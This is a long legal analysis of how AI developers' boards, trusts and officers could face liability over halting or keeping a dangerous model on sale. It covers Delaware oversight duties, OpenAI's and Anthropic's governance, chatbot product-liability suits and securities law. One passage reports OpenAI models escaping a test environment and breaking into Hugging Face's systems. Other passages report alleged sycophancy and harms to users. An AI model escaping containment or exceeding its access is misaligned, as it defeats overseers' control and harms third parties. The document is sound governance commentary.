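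Otherwise the trustees have to work through the directors. A board majority can order the chief executive to stop a model, or dismiss a chief executive who refuses. If the trustees learned that management planned to release a dangerous model within days, they could warn the directors and threaten to replace some of them, but they could not order management to stop. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit mandate for the board to have the final say on such a release. Delaware law partly makes up for this by giving the board authority over the whole business, but the board would have to use that authority before the release.

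### What trust-elected directors owe

Delaware directors owe the same duties whoever elected them. In *Phillips v. Insituform* (1987), the Court of Chancery rejected the argument that directors elected by a special class of stock owe that class a special duty. All seven of Anthropic's directors must therefore meet the balancing requirement, including the three the founders elect. A director who backed a halt could not defend it in court on the ground that the trustees wanted it. Trust-elected directors would also have no special excuse for ignoring stockholders' losses from the halt.

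Their incentives are different, though, because a director whom the trustees chose has no reason to fear the investors' votes. KSL reports that this protection could disappear if Class T ever passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, but the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

Delaware's 2025 amendments treat anyone with the right to choose a majority of the board as a controlling stockholder. The trust may qualify, but this is arguable because employees may have a vote on the fourth seat. Controlling stockholders get into legal trouble mainly by taking benefits that other stockholders do not share, and the trustees have no financial stake that would let them profit from a halt.

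Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg, worth roughly $20 billion at the listing value. If a halt cut Anthropic's value by 0.54%, as it did at the invented company, each founder would lose more than $100 million on paper. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so part of that loss would fall on charities. A stockholder would still find it hard to argue that the founders had ordered the halt for personal gain.

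### OpenAI's board in November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's directors had more legal freedom than Anthropic's have now. They ran a nonprofit that controlled the business, and investors could not vote them out. On 17 November they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, many of them for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

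Reuters reported during those days that some investors were considering suing the board, but none appears to have done so. They would probably have struggled to win, because the nonprofit's directors owed their duties to its mission and OpenAI had told investors that the mission took precedence over profit.

The dismissal did not halt a product, and an independent review later attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than to concern about safety. It is still the clearest evidence that legal freedom is of little use to a board that loses its staff. The directors could lawfully have stayed, but the company might have had no employees left.

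A halt need not provoke the same revolt. In 2023 the directors explained the removal of a popular leader to employees with one vague phrase. A board that withdrew a model could show employees test results, and some researchers might have asked for the withdrawal themselves. The 2023 revolt is a more direct warning for Anthropic's trustees, whose last resort against a reckless chief executive is to elect directors who will dismiss him. He would also be a founder, with a share in 50.1% of the general vote.

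### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26% stake. California's attorney general reviewed the change because the nonprofit holds charitable assets in the state, and agreed not to object if OpenAI kept the promises listed in the attorney general's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

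The OpenAI Foundation alone can appoint OpenAI's directors, and it can also remove them. These rights come from its Class N stock, and the foundation keeps them until its own board decides to give up the stock. Anthropic also has Class N stock, but it carries almost no votes.

The memorandum also lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when a model meets the company's own thresholds for release. Anthropic's trustees lack this power. It clearly covers withholding or delaying a model, but less clearly covers withdrawing one already on sale, and training is not a release. The company must separately sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. That right may reach further, but OpenAI has not published the contract.

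#### Directors who may not consider money

Under the memorandum, the charter must require the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. On these issues, directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders", and they do not balance three interests as they otherwise would.

OpenAI's clause would change the invented company's case, in which a pension fund sues over the 90-day halt because nobody asked what it would cost. In an ordinary PBC, that omission could take the directors outside the safe harbor. Directors with OpenAI's clause could answer that the charter forbade them to weigh the $540 million. The fund would then have to argue either that the halt was a commercial decision, to which the clause did not apply, or that a charter cannot remove an interest that section 365(a) requires directors to balance. The memorandum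 describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), which lets a charter alter the board's usual powers, but no court has ruled on the point.

The clause also restricts a board that wants to keep selling. OpenAI's directors cannot lawfully give any weight to revenue when they decide whether a model is safe enough to release, though Anthropic's directors can give it some.

#### How the committee has used its power

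At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates makes ordinary release decisions after an internal group has assessed the risks, but the Safety and Security Committee has intervened at least twice. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 in *Musk v. Altman*, a suit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Not For Private Gain (2026), a critical review by lawyers at two advocacy groups, quotes his testimony that the committee had "formally requested a delay of models" on two occasions. Kolter also said that the committee's requests for more data had delayed other models and that nobody had pushed back.

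Kolter's sworn testimony is evidence that a body outside the company's management has made the company wait. The quoted testimony gives no dates, lengths or costs, so the delays may have been a few days each. It is much easier for a committee to ask for another week of tests than to take a profitable model off the market.

The committee also depends on what the company tells it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain found no public information on whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures that led to the break-in. It also found no evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time directors, had dedicated staff.

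Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita law professor at Loyola, told Stokel-Walker that for people on both boards "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." She still thinks the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals that would have left the nonprofit mainly to make grants. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the foundation had a year to ensure that at least two of its directors, including the committee's chair, did not sit on the company's board. Kolter was the only such director until September 2026, when Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board and became a non-voting observer at the company.

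| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors | The trust elects four, one of them subject to a check; the founders' votes decide three | The foundation appoints all of them |
| Who normally decides on a release | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or someone he designates |
| What the outside body can stop | Releases whose risk report needs its approval | Any release, on safety grounds |
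| Whether directors weigh stockholders' money in safety decisions | Yes, alongside two other interests | No |
| Who can go to court | Trustees, the company, the founders' company, or investors with 10% | California's attorney general |

California's attorney general can take disputes to a San Francisco court without owning any shares, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The foundation must also give him 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control of the company or gives up its sole right to appoint directors. These terms make the OpenAI arrangement easier for an outsider to enforce, if whoever holds the office wants to. An expert told Fortune that, if the company's structure lowered its share price in a public offering, they would not be surprised to see OpenAI ask to change the agreement.

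### How much protection these bodies give

The 2024 post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that Anthropic would have published the trust agreement if the details had looked good. The company filed the agreement in October 2026, and its terms partly support that suspicion, because almost no outsider can enforce it. But the terms do not make the trust powerless, since investors cannot remove the directors the trustees choose, and even the founders need the employees' help to influence the fourth seat.

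Frazier calls the structure one of the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" who serve as trustees. He notes that Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the company's mission or weaken the trust's independence. The trust and the company have not always been clearly separate, since Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in 2026 to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Mowshowitz worries that the trust looks like a body for good governance in general rather than for AI safety. None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety research, so they would have to rely on others to tell them that a model was dangerous.

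Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor, made one of the better arguments for taking such trusts seriously while criticising corporate promises. In a 2020 article with Lucian Bebchuk, he argued that directors told to serve everyone will still favour stockholders, because stockholders elect them and their pay depends on the share price. By that reasoning, a statute that merely tells directors to balance three interests changes little, whereas a trust that elects them removes the pressure of stockholder votes, though not of pay in stock. *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026), a November 2026 discussion with Tallarita, covers what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

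Stavros Gadinis has more confidence in the scrutiny that comes with a stock market listing. The trust agreement supports his view, because outsiders had asked for it for three years without getting it, and the listing made it public. Publication lets employees, journalists and large investors see when the trustees leave a seat empty or the nominating committee rejects their candidate, provided the company discloses it, but does not give any of them a vote.

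Opinions also differ on whether investors should be able to end the trust. An academic paper described in Fortune rates Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, stressing that Anthropic's investors have this power. Investors will more readily fund a company if they have some escape from incompetent trustees. But the same power is a threat to a director deciding whether to halt a model, because a long and expensive halt might unite enough investors to use it. The founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, so that threat is remote unless they join in.

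No director has yet had to defy the founders and rely on the trustees' protection, because Anthropic's management supported both of its halts in 2026. For now, an Anthropic director who votes for a halt is very safe from outside investors and reasonably safe if the founders agree. If the founders object, the director's position depends on which seat the director holds.

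## Liability for keeping a dangerous product running

Stockholders can also sue directors who keep a dangerous product on sale, and insurers have paid hundreds of millions of dollars to settle such cases. People injured by the product can sue the company. A board deciding whether to halt a model must weigh these risks against the much smaller risk of a suit over lost revenue.

### Oversight claims

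An oversight claim, also called a Caremark claim, accuses directors of failing to supervise the company. The name comes from a 1996 Delaware case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. The plaintiff can argue that the directors never set up any system for learning about a serious risk, or that they had a system and consciously ignored its warnings.

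Both versions of the claim require bad faith. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors are liable only if they knew they were not doing their job. A board that misjudges a safety report has been careless at worst, but one that chooses not to find out whether its product is hurting people has stopped trying to serve the company, which the court treated as disloyalty. An exculpation clause therefore does not protect these directors, as Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, points out in an article on AI and boards.

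### Blue Bell, Clovis and Boeing

For two decades judges dismissed most of these claims early, but the Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made them more credible. The case arose from a listeria outbreak in early 2015 at Blue Bell Creameries, a large ice cream maker. Three people died. The company recalled all its products, closed all its plants and laid off more than a third of its workers.

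Managers had received reports of contamination for years, but the board had no committee or regular discussion time for food safety, and no rule requiring managers to pass on bad news. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and that inspectors had visited its plants. The court replied that this did not show that the directors themselves had tried to monitor the one risk that could destroy an ice cream company. It unanimously reversed the dismissal, and the case settled for $60 million in 2020.

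Clovis Oncology's board had a monitoring system. The company was developing a lung cancer drug, and its trial rules counted a patient as responding only if a second scan confirmed that the tumour had shrunk. Managers told investors that about 60% of patients responded, a figure that included unconfirmed cases. The confirmed rates were 28% and 34% for two doses. The share price fell about 70% in November 2015, and Clovis later abandoned the drug.

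In 2019 the Court of Chancery let the oversight claim against Clovis's directors proceed because they had allegedly done nothing after receiving reports showing that managers were breaking the clinical trial rules. In separate cases, Clovis settled with investors for $142 million in cash and stock and paid the Securities and Exchange Commission a $20 million penalty.

The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021) is the closest of these cases to a refusal to halt. A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. The judge let both versions of the oversight claim proceed. The plaintiffs alleged that the directors set up no system for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two (ruling summarised in The D&O Diary, 2021).

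Boeing's board had no safety committee and, according to the complaint, treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The lead director later told journalists that the board had considered grounding the plane after that crash. The complaint alleged that this was untrue, and the judge took the alleged falsehood as a sign that the directors knew they should have considered a grounding. Insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle. By then American regulators had grounded the plane for 20 months, probably much longer than the board would have chosen.

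### Profit from lawbreaking and the duties of officers

In 2010 an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Stockholders alleged that Massey's managers had treated safety fines as a cost of doing business. In *In re Massey Energy* (2011), Leo Strine, then a judge of the Court of Chancery, wrote that directors cannot be loyal to a Delaware corporation by "knowingly causing it to seek profit by ...". He thought the oversight claim plausible but let a competitor buy the company. The claim belonged to Massey, so it passed to the buyer when the sale closed, and the stockholders lost their right to pursue it.

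In a later suit on a similar theory, stockholders accused Meta's leaders of letting the company break a 2012 privacy order. The defendants settled for $190 million during the trial in July 2025.

Officers have oversight duties too. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), Laster refused to dismiss a claim that the company's head of human resources had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. He held that an officer must watch for problems within their own area and report serious ones upwards. A chief scientist at an AI company who learns of dangerous test results and tells nobody could therefore be liable, though the head of marketing probably would not be.

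Five weeks later Laster dismissed the claims against the McDonald's directors. An imperfect response is not bad faith, and the directors had responded to the reports of harassment by hiring consultants and revising the company's policies, among other things.

### Why most oversight claims fail

Courts often describe failed oversight as possibly the hardest theory in corporate law to win on, and Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* repeats that description. Most plaintiffs cannot point to company records that show what the directors knew. No Delaware court appears to have made an outside director pay damages on this theory after a full trial. The large sums have all come from settlements, usually reached after a judge refused to dismiss the case.

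The SolarWinds case suggests that an AI disaster would not necessarily make a company's directors liable. Hackers, probably working for Russia, hid malicious code in SolarWinds software, and it reached up to 18,000 customers. The board had not discussed cybersecurity for about two years. The Court of Chancery still dismissed the suit against the directors in 2022, because they had assigned the subject to committees and had not knowingly let the company break any law. The judge doubted that failing to manage an ordinary business risk could amount to bad faith, except perhaps in an extreme case.

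AI developers fall somewhere between Blue Bell and SolarWinds. The Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics' *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* notes that Delaware's judges have given no clear test for which risks are "mission critical", meaning important enough to need the board's own attention. It suggests that AI might qualify where it is the essence of a company's business. A developer that sells one model resembles Blue Bell, which sold only ice cream. But few statutes specify how safe a language model must be, while food and aircraft makers work under detailed safety laws.

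That gap is narrowing. Since January 2026, for example, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If a board knowingly sold a model in breach of its own framework, a plaintiff could allege the kind of legal violation that was missing in the SolarWinds case.

### A written warning from the safety team

Suppose the invented company's safety team tells the board in writing that criminals are using the model to break into hospital networks. The team's best filter stops only half the attempts, and the team recommends withdrawing the model for 90 days.

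| What the directors do | Likely fate of an oversight claim |
|---|---|
| Halt the model | It fails, because they acted on the warning |
| Question the team, add the filter, keep selling and set a date to review the results | It probably fails, even if the decision turns out badly |
| Receive the memo and never discuss it | It has a good chance of surviving a motion to dismiss |
| Never see the memo, because the company has no way of sending safety warnings to the board | It could survive as a claim that no monitoring system existed |
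| Keep selling after lawyers advise that the sale is illegal | It probably survives, whatever the minutes say about profit |

The safety team's memo makes a halt easier to defend because the directors can rely on it as a report from competent employees and use it to rebut a claim that they panicked. If they refuse to halt, the memo shows that they knew about the danger. They can still disagree with it, since a safety team may be wrong or may recommend withdrawals too often, but they need to record their reasons. A second opinion from outside testers and a written reply to the team would also help.

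Stockholders would probably find the memo among the board papers they are allowed to inspect. If the whole board had ignored it, the directors would struggle to show that they could judge the claim impartially.

Having the safety team give its warnings orally, as some lawyers might advise, is poor protection. Employees can testify about what they said, and a board that receives nothing in writing starts to resemble Blue Bell's.

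In a public benefit corporation, the safe harbor for balancing decisions would probably not protect directors who never discussed the memo, because they made no decision.

The sums at stake also differ. If the break-ins eventually cost the invented company $2 billion in settlements, plaintiffs bringing an oversight claim would seek that amount from the directors, and the exculpation clause would not block the claim. Plaintiffs who alleged that the directors halted the model carelessly would seek $540 million at most, and the clause would block their claim.

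### Suits by people whom a model has harmed

An injured person usually sues the company for negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care, or under product liability law. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff has to show only that the product was defective and caused the harm, however careful the company was. Relatives can bring a wrongful-death claim on either basis.

Megan Garcia brought the first prominent case against a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred the suit, and allowed product liability claims about the app's design to proceed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her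 case and several similar ones. Fortune (2026) reported that they disclosed no terms and admitted no liability in the court filings. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the dispute.

A California court coordinated twelve other suits against OpenAI in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 cases before Judge Ethan Schulman in San Francisco, as Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports.

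OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product. If courts agree, the strict liability claims would fail and the families would have to prove negligence. The families reply that the company designed the chatbot to create emotional intimacy and that this design is a defect. No court appears to have ruled on the point by early December. In the European Union, a directive covering products put on the market after 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product.

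Other plaintiffs allege different kinds of harm. In one suit, parents blame ChatGPT for the death of their daughter, who had epilepsy, saying it designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Another suit concerns the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss that suit, arguing that the company could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

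A developer would find it harder to argue that it could not have foreseen a type of harm if its own staff had warned of it. In California, a written warning can also expose the company to punitive damages, which a jury adds as punishment and which the state does not let insurers pay. The plaintiff must show that an officer, director or senior manager was personally involved, for example by consciously disregarding other people's safety. A memo addressed to the board is strong evidence that the directors knew of the danger.

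State governments have begun to use internal warnings in this way. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, and Florida had already sued in June. The eight states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The complaints rely partly on whistleblowers and other insiders to argue that OpenAI should have known of the dangers, and they quote its admissions about the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Iowa added a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Withholding a model from customers would not answer that claim if the company kept running the model internally.

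These are allegations, and no verdict has yet established how much a developer would owe for such harm. The company would normally pay any damages. Some of the private suits also name Sam Altman, since an officer who personally takes part in a wrong can be liable directly to the victim. An exculpation clause would not protect an officer from such a claim, because it limits only directors' and officers' liability to the corporation and its stockholders.

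### Laws that require a company to withdraw a system

Article 20 of the European Union's AI Act applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. A provider that has reason to think its system does not comply with the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must tell the businesses that distribute or use it. If the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

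Article 20 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Until the relevant date, a board cannot cite the article as a legal obligation to halt.

Even after those dates, Article 20 will not cover every chatbot. Models such as Claude and GPT fall under separate rules for general-purpose AI, and their developers are subject to Article 20 only if they also provide a high-risk system. Under Article 93, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, in which case the halt would not be voluntary.

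American courts seldom require a company to recall a product it has already sold unless a statute or regulator does. Many follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the case law. Under it, a company that voluntarily starts a recall can also be liable for carrying it out carelessly. For example, a developer might take its chatbot offline but forget that the same model still runs inside a customer's medical app.

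Having no duty to recall protects an AI company less than it protects a carmaker, because a carmaker supplies each car once, while an AI developer supplies its model again each time somebody sends it a message. Someone the model injures 50 days after the safety team's memo can simply argue that the company should not have supplied it on the day of the injury.

### Whether a halt admits fault

Directors may fear that earlier victims will cite a halt as an admission of fault. If a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars the plaintiff from using that measure to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defective product or design, or the need for a warning. Without such a rule, companies would have a reason not to fix or halt dangerous products. A safety measure is also weak evidence of fault, because companies make improvements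 for many reasons.

Character.AI barred minors from its platform in October 2025, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*. The ban shows how the rule works. Garcia's son had died 20 months earlier, and her case was in federal court. At a trial, she could not have used the ban to prove that the earlier app was defective. But if Character.AI had argued that it had no practical way to keep minors out, she could have used the ban to rebut that.

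The rule excludes evidence of the halt only when a plaintiff offers it to prove fault. A court may admit it to show that a precaution was feasible or that the company controlled the product, if the company disputes the point. A plaintiff may also use it to contradict a witness. For example, if a chief executive testified that nobody could have made the model safer, the plaintiff could ask why the company withdrew it. Judges apply this exception cautiously because plaintiffs could otherwise use the halt to contradict almost any defence evidence.

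The rule also requires that the measure come after the plaintiff's injury. Suppose a company halts its model in March and puts it back on sale unchanged in June. Someone injured in February could not use the halt to prove fault, but someone injured in July could, and would argue that the company had known enough to stop and had started again anyway. Many federal courts also refuse to apply the rule to measures a government required, so a voluntary halt may receive more protection than an ordered one.

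Rule 407 limits what a jury may hear, but plaintiffs can still demand relevant material before trial, including the board's minutes, the test results and the safety team's messages, even if they could never show it to a jury. The rule does not cover the original memo if the team wrote it before the injury. Many courts also admit a company's later investigation of an accident, because they do not treat studying a problem as fixing it. Legal privilege may protect a lawyer's advice, but it does not protect an engineer's report merely because someone sent the lawyer a copy.

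In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. It then published an explanation disclosing that, before the release, some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. Rule 407 would cover the withdrawal, but not the testers' comments, and perhaps not the explanation.

The fear that a withdrawal will be treated as a confession is better founded in California's state courts, where the 33 coordinated cases are pending. California has a similar rule, section 1151 of its Evidence Code, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the section does not apply to strict product liability. If ChatGPT counts as a product, the families could use a later withdrawal as evidence that it was defective. If it counts as a service, they would be left with negligence claims, and section 1151 would bar them from using the withdrawal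 to prove fault. Under the new European directive, courts may consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, but a recall does not by itself create a presumption of defect.

Even in California, a company gains little by keeping a model on sale to avoid creating evidence. Evidence of the halt would help only people who already have claims, and they would still have to prove that the model caused their injuries. Each further month of sales could add new victims, who could use the safety team's memo to show that the company knew of the danger.

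## Securities suits when a halt moves the share price

Suppose the invented company has a billion shares trading at $100, and they fall to $90 on the day it announces its 90-day halt. Its market value drops by $10 billion, more than 18 times the $540 million that the halt costs, because investors are also allowing for a longer halt, customers who never return and the danger itself. Anyone who bought shares the day before has lost $10 on each and may want to sue.

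Securities law gives a buyer of the company's shares a claim only if somebody misled investors. In *Santa Fe Industries v. Green* (1977), the US Supreme Court held that treating stockholders unfairly is not securities fraud unless it involves deception or manipulation. A buyer therefore cannot win by proving that the board was foolish to stop the model. The business judgment rule and the safe harbor for directors of public benefit corporations protect the decision to stop the model, but not false statements about it. Exculpation clauses don't protect directors from federal securities claims either.

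### What a plaintiff must prove under Rule 10b-5

Most of these suits rely on Rule 10b-5, an anti-fraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator. Investors usually sue together as a class and must prove a false statement, intent, reliance and loss.

The statement must have been false or misleading when the company made it, on a matter that a reasonable investor would consider important. "Safety is our highest priority" is usually too vague to count, whereas "The model passed all our tests of whether it would help hackers" can be checked against the test results. Silence is generally lawful. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a pure omission does not violate Rule 10b-5(b), which covers misleading statements, although a half-truth does. A company that has said nothing about its hacking tests is therefore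 in a better position than one that has published only the good results.

The plaintiff must also show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about it. Under *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the facts in the complaint must support an inference of knowledge or recklessness at least as strong as any innocent explanation. A halt alone is poor evidence of intent, because executives who wanted to hide a danger would be unlikely to draw attention to it by withdrawing the product. A dated memo from the safety team describing the danger is much better evidence. If the chief executive read the memo on 3 March and told analysts on 10 March that testing had found nothing serious, the company would have trouble getting the case dismissed.

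Few investors read every statement a company makes, so class actions would be impossible if each investor had to prove reliance individually. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the US Supreme Court solved this by allowing courts to presume reliance. The reasoning was that a share's price in an efficient market reflects public information, so anyone who trusts the price relies indirectly on what the company has said. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price.

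Finally, the falsehood must have caused the loss. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), the Supreme Court held that paying too much for a share is not enough to show this, because a buyer who resells before the truth emerges may get the same inflated price.

### How much of the $10 billion investors could recover

Suppose the invented company announced in January that its model had passed every hacking test, when it had failed one. An honest announcement would have lowered the share price by $4. The company halts the model in June and discloses the failed test the same day.

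| Investor | Fall in value on the day of the halt | Recoverable loss per share |
|---|---|---|
| Bought before January and still holds | $10 | None, because the price was not yet inflated |
| Bought in March and sold in May | None | Usually none |
| Bought in March and still holds | $10 | $4 |
| Bought after the announcement | None | None |

If investors bought 300 million shares between January and June and still held them, the company would owe them $4 a share, or $1.2 billion. If the January statement had been true, the company would owe nothing, even though its stockholders had lost $10 billion.

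The plaintiffs would argue that the failed test exposed the same danger that led to the halt, so what the company hid caused the whole $10 fall. That would raise the claim to $3 billion. The company would reply that the board could have added a filter and kept selling, so $6 of the fall came from its decision to stop. Some courts let investors recover when a concealed risk comes true, so the answer depends on how directly the hidden fact led to the halt. If a new problem unrelated to the failed test prompted the halt, the plaintiffs would be left with the $4 at most.

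Each side would hire economists to run an event study. This estimates how much the share price would have moved without the company's news, given how the market and the industry moved, and attributes the rest of the movement to the news. It works best when there is only one piece of news. Here the halt and the failed test became public together, so the economists cannot determine from the price movement alone how much of it each caused.

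Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a buyer who still holds the shares cannot recover more than the difference between the purchase price and the average price over the 90 days after the correction. If the price rebounded as engineers repaired the model and averaged $97 over those 90 days, a buyer at $100 could recover no more than $3 a share, and the total would fall to $900 million.

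The company would normally compensate investors who bought while the falsehood inflated the share price. Its present stockholders would bear that cost, including those who held their shares throughout and gained nothing from the falsehood.

### Statements and trades that create liability

A securities suit over a halt would most likely focus on the company's earlier assurances about the model. So far, suits over AI have mainly alleged that companies exaggerated what their AI could do. Cohen Milstein (2025), a law firm that represents investors, cites a count of 13 such cases in 2024, more than double the number in 2023. The same legal theory would apply to a developer that exaggerated its model's safety.

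Warnings can mislead too, if a company describes something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that the risks it faced had not materially changed. When the flaw became public that October, Google announced that it would close the consumer version of the network. Investors sued over the quarterly reports, not the closure. A federal appeals court allowed those claims to proceed, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. An AI company whose board has voted for a halt should stop telling investors that it "may" one day have to withdraw a model.

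#### Revenue forecasts

Under the 1995 act's safe harbor, a company is not liable for a forecast that it labels as a forecast and accompanies with meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without those warnings, the plaintiff has to prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false. The safe harbor does not cover statements of present fact, such as a claim that the model has passed its tests.

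Suppose the invented company's board votes on Monday to halt the model, and on Wednesday the finance chief repeats a forecast that the model will bring in $900 million over the next three months. The usual warning about possible delays would give the company little protection, because the board has already decided on the halt. The finance chief also knows the forecast is wrong, or should have been told.

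If nobody repeats the forecast, the legal position is less clear, because federal appeals courts disagree about whether a company must update a forecast that was honest when made. The Seventh Circuit has rejected such a duty, while some other courts recognise a narrow one. A board can avoid the dispute by withdrawing the forecast in the press release that announces the halt.

#### Telling some investors first

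A company about to cut off a service has good reasons to warn its largest customers. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, if it gives important unpublished information to investment professionals, or to stockholders likely to trade on it, it must also make that information public. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure is deliberate. After an accidental leak, it generally has 24 hours or until the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later.

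Regulation FD does not cover disclosures to ordinary customers or to anyone who agrees to keep the news confidential. But some AI customers are also investors, such as Amazon and Google, which own Anthropic shares and do business with the company. A call to either about an approaching halt would need a confidentiality agreement. Only the SEC can enforce the regulation, and a breach does not by itself give investors a claim under Rule 10b-5.

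#### Share sales before the announcement

A director of the invented company who knows about the halt and sells $10 million of stock the day before the announcement avoids a $1 million loss and commits insider trading. The SEC can recover the $1 million and seek a penalty of up to three times that amount, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. Investors who bought stock at about the same time can also sue the director.

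The sale would also strengthen the class action against the company, because the plaintiffs can cite it as evidence of a motive for the silence. Executives can reduce this risk by arranging sales in advance under a written plan. They must adopt the plan in good faith, before they learn the news, and directors and officers must wait at least 90 days before the first sale. A board that begins to discuss a halt should stop trades outside such plans by everyone who knows about it.

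### When a company must announce a halt

American law does not generally require a listed company to disclose important news at once. The company must file a Form 8-K within four business days of certain events. A product halt is not one of them, but some of its possible consequences are, such as ending a major contract, committing to close a business at material cost or concluding that an asset has lost much of its value. Otherwise, the company may not have to disclose the halt until its next quarterly report, where managers must discuss known trends that are likely to affect revenue.

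In practice the company cannot wait that long, because customers notice immediately when a model goes offline. Nasdaq's rules also require companies to disclose material news promptly, with exceptions, and to notify the exchange at least ten minutes before any such announcement during the trading day. The exchange may suspend trading while investors absorb the news. European Union law is stricter, because a company listed there must publish inside information as soon as possible and may delay only under specified conditions.

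If criminals could exploit the flaw that caused the halt, a detailed explanation might help them do so before engineers repair it. The company may therefore say that it stopped the model for safety reasons and leave out the technical details. But it must not blame routine maintenance, because that would be a new and knowingly false statement.

### Section 11 and Anthropic's prospectus

A company that has recently sold shares to the public faces a stricter rule under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the registration statement, including the prospectus.

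| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Statements covered | Any public statement | The registration statement |
| Omissions | Only if they make another statement misleading | Also facts that the law required the company to include |
| Intent | Knowledge or recklessness | Not required |
| Reliance | Required, but usually presumed | Usually not required |
| Cause of the loss | The plaintiff must prove that the falsehood caused it | The defendant must prove that something else did |
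| Limit on damages | The loss that the falsehood caused | Based on the offering price at most |

The company is liable even for an innocent mistake. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not false merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undermine it. "We believe our models are safe to release" would be risky in a prospectus if the safety team had advised against releasing one of them. The 1995 safe harbor for forecasts does not cover initial public offerings, though courts have long given some weight to specific warnings printed beside a forecast.

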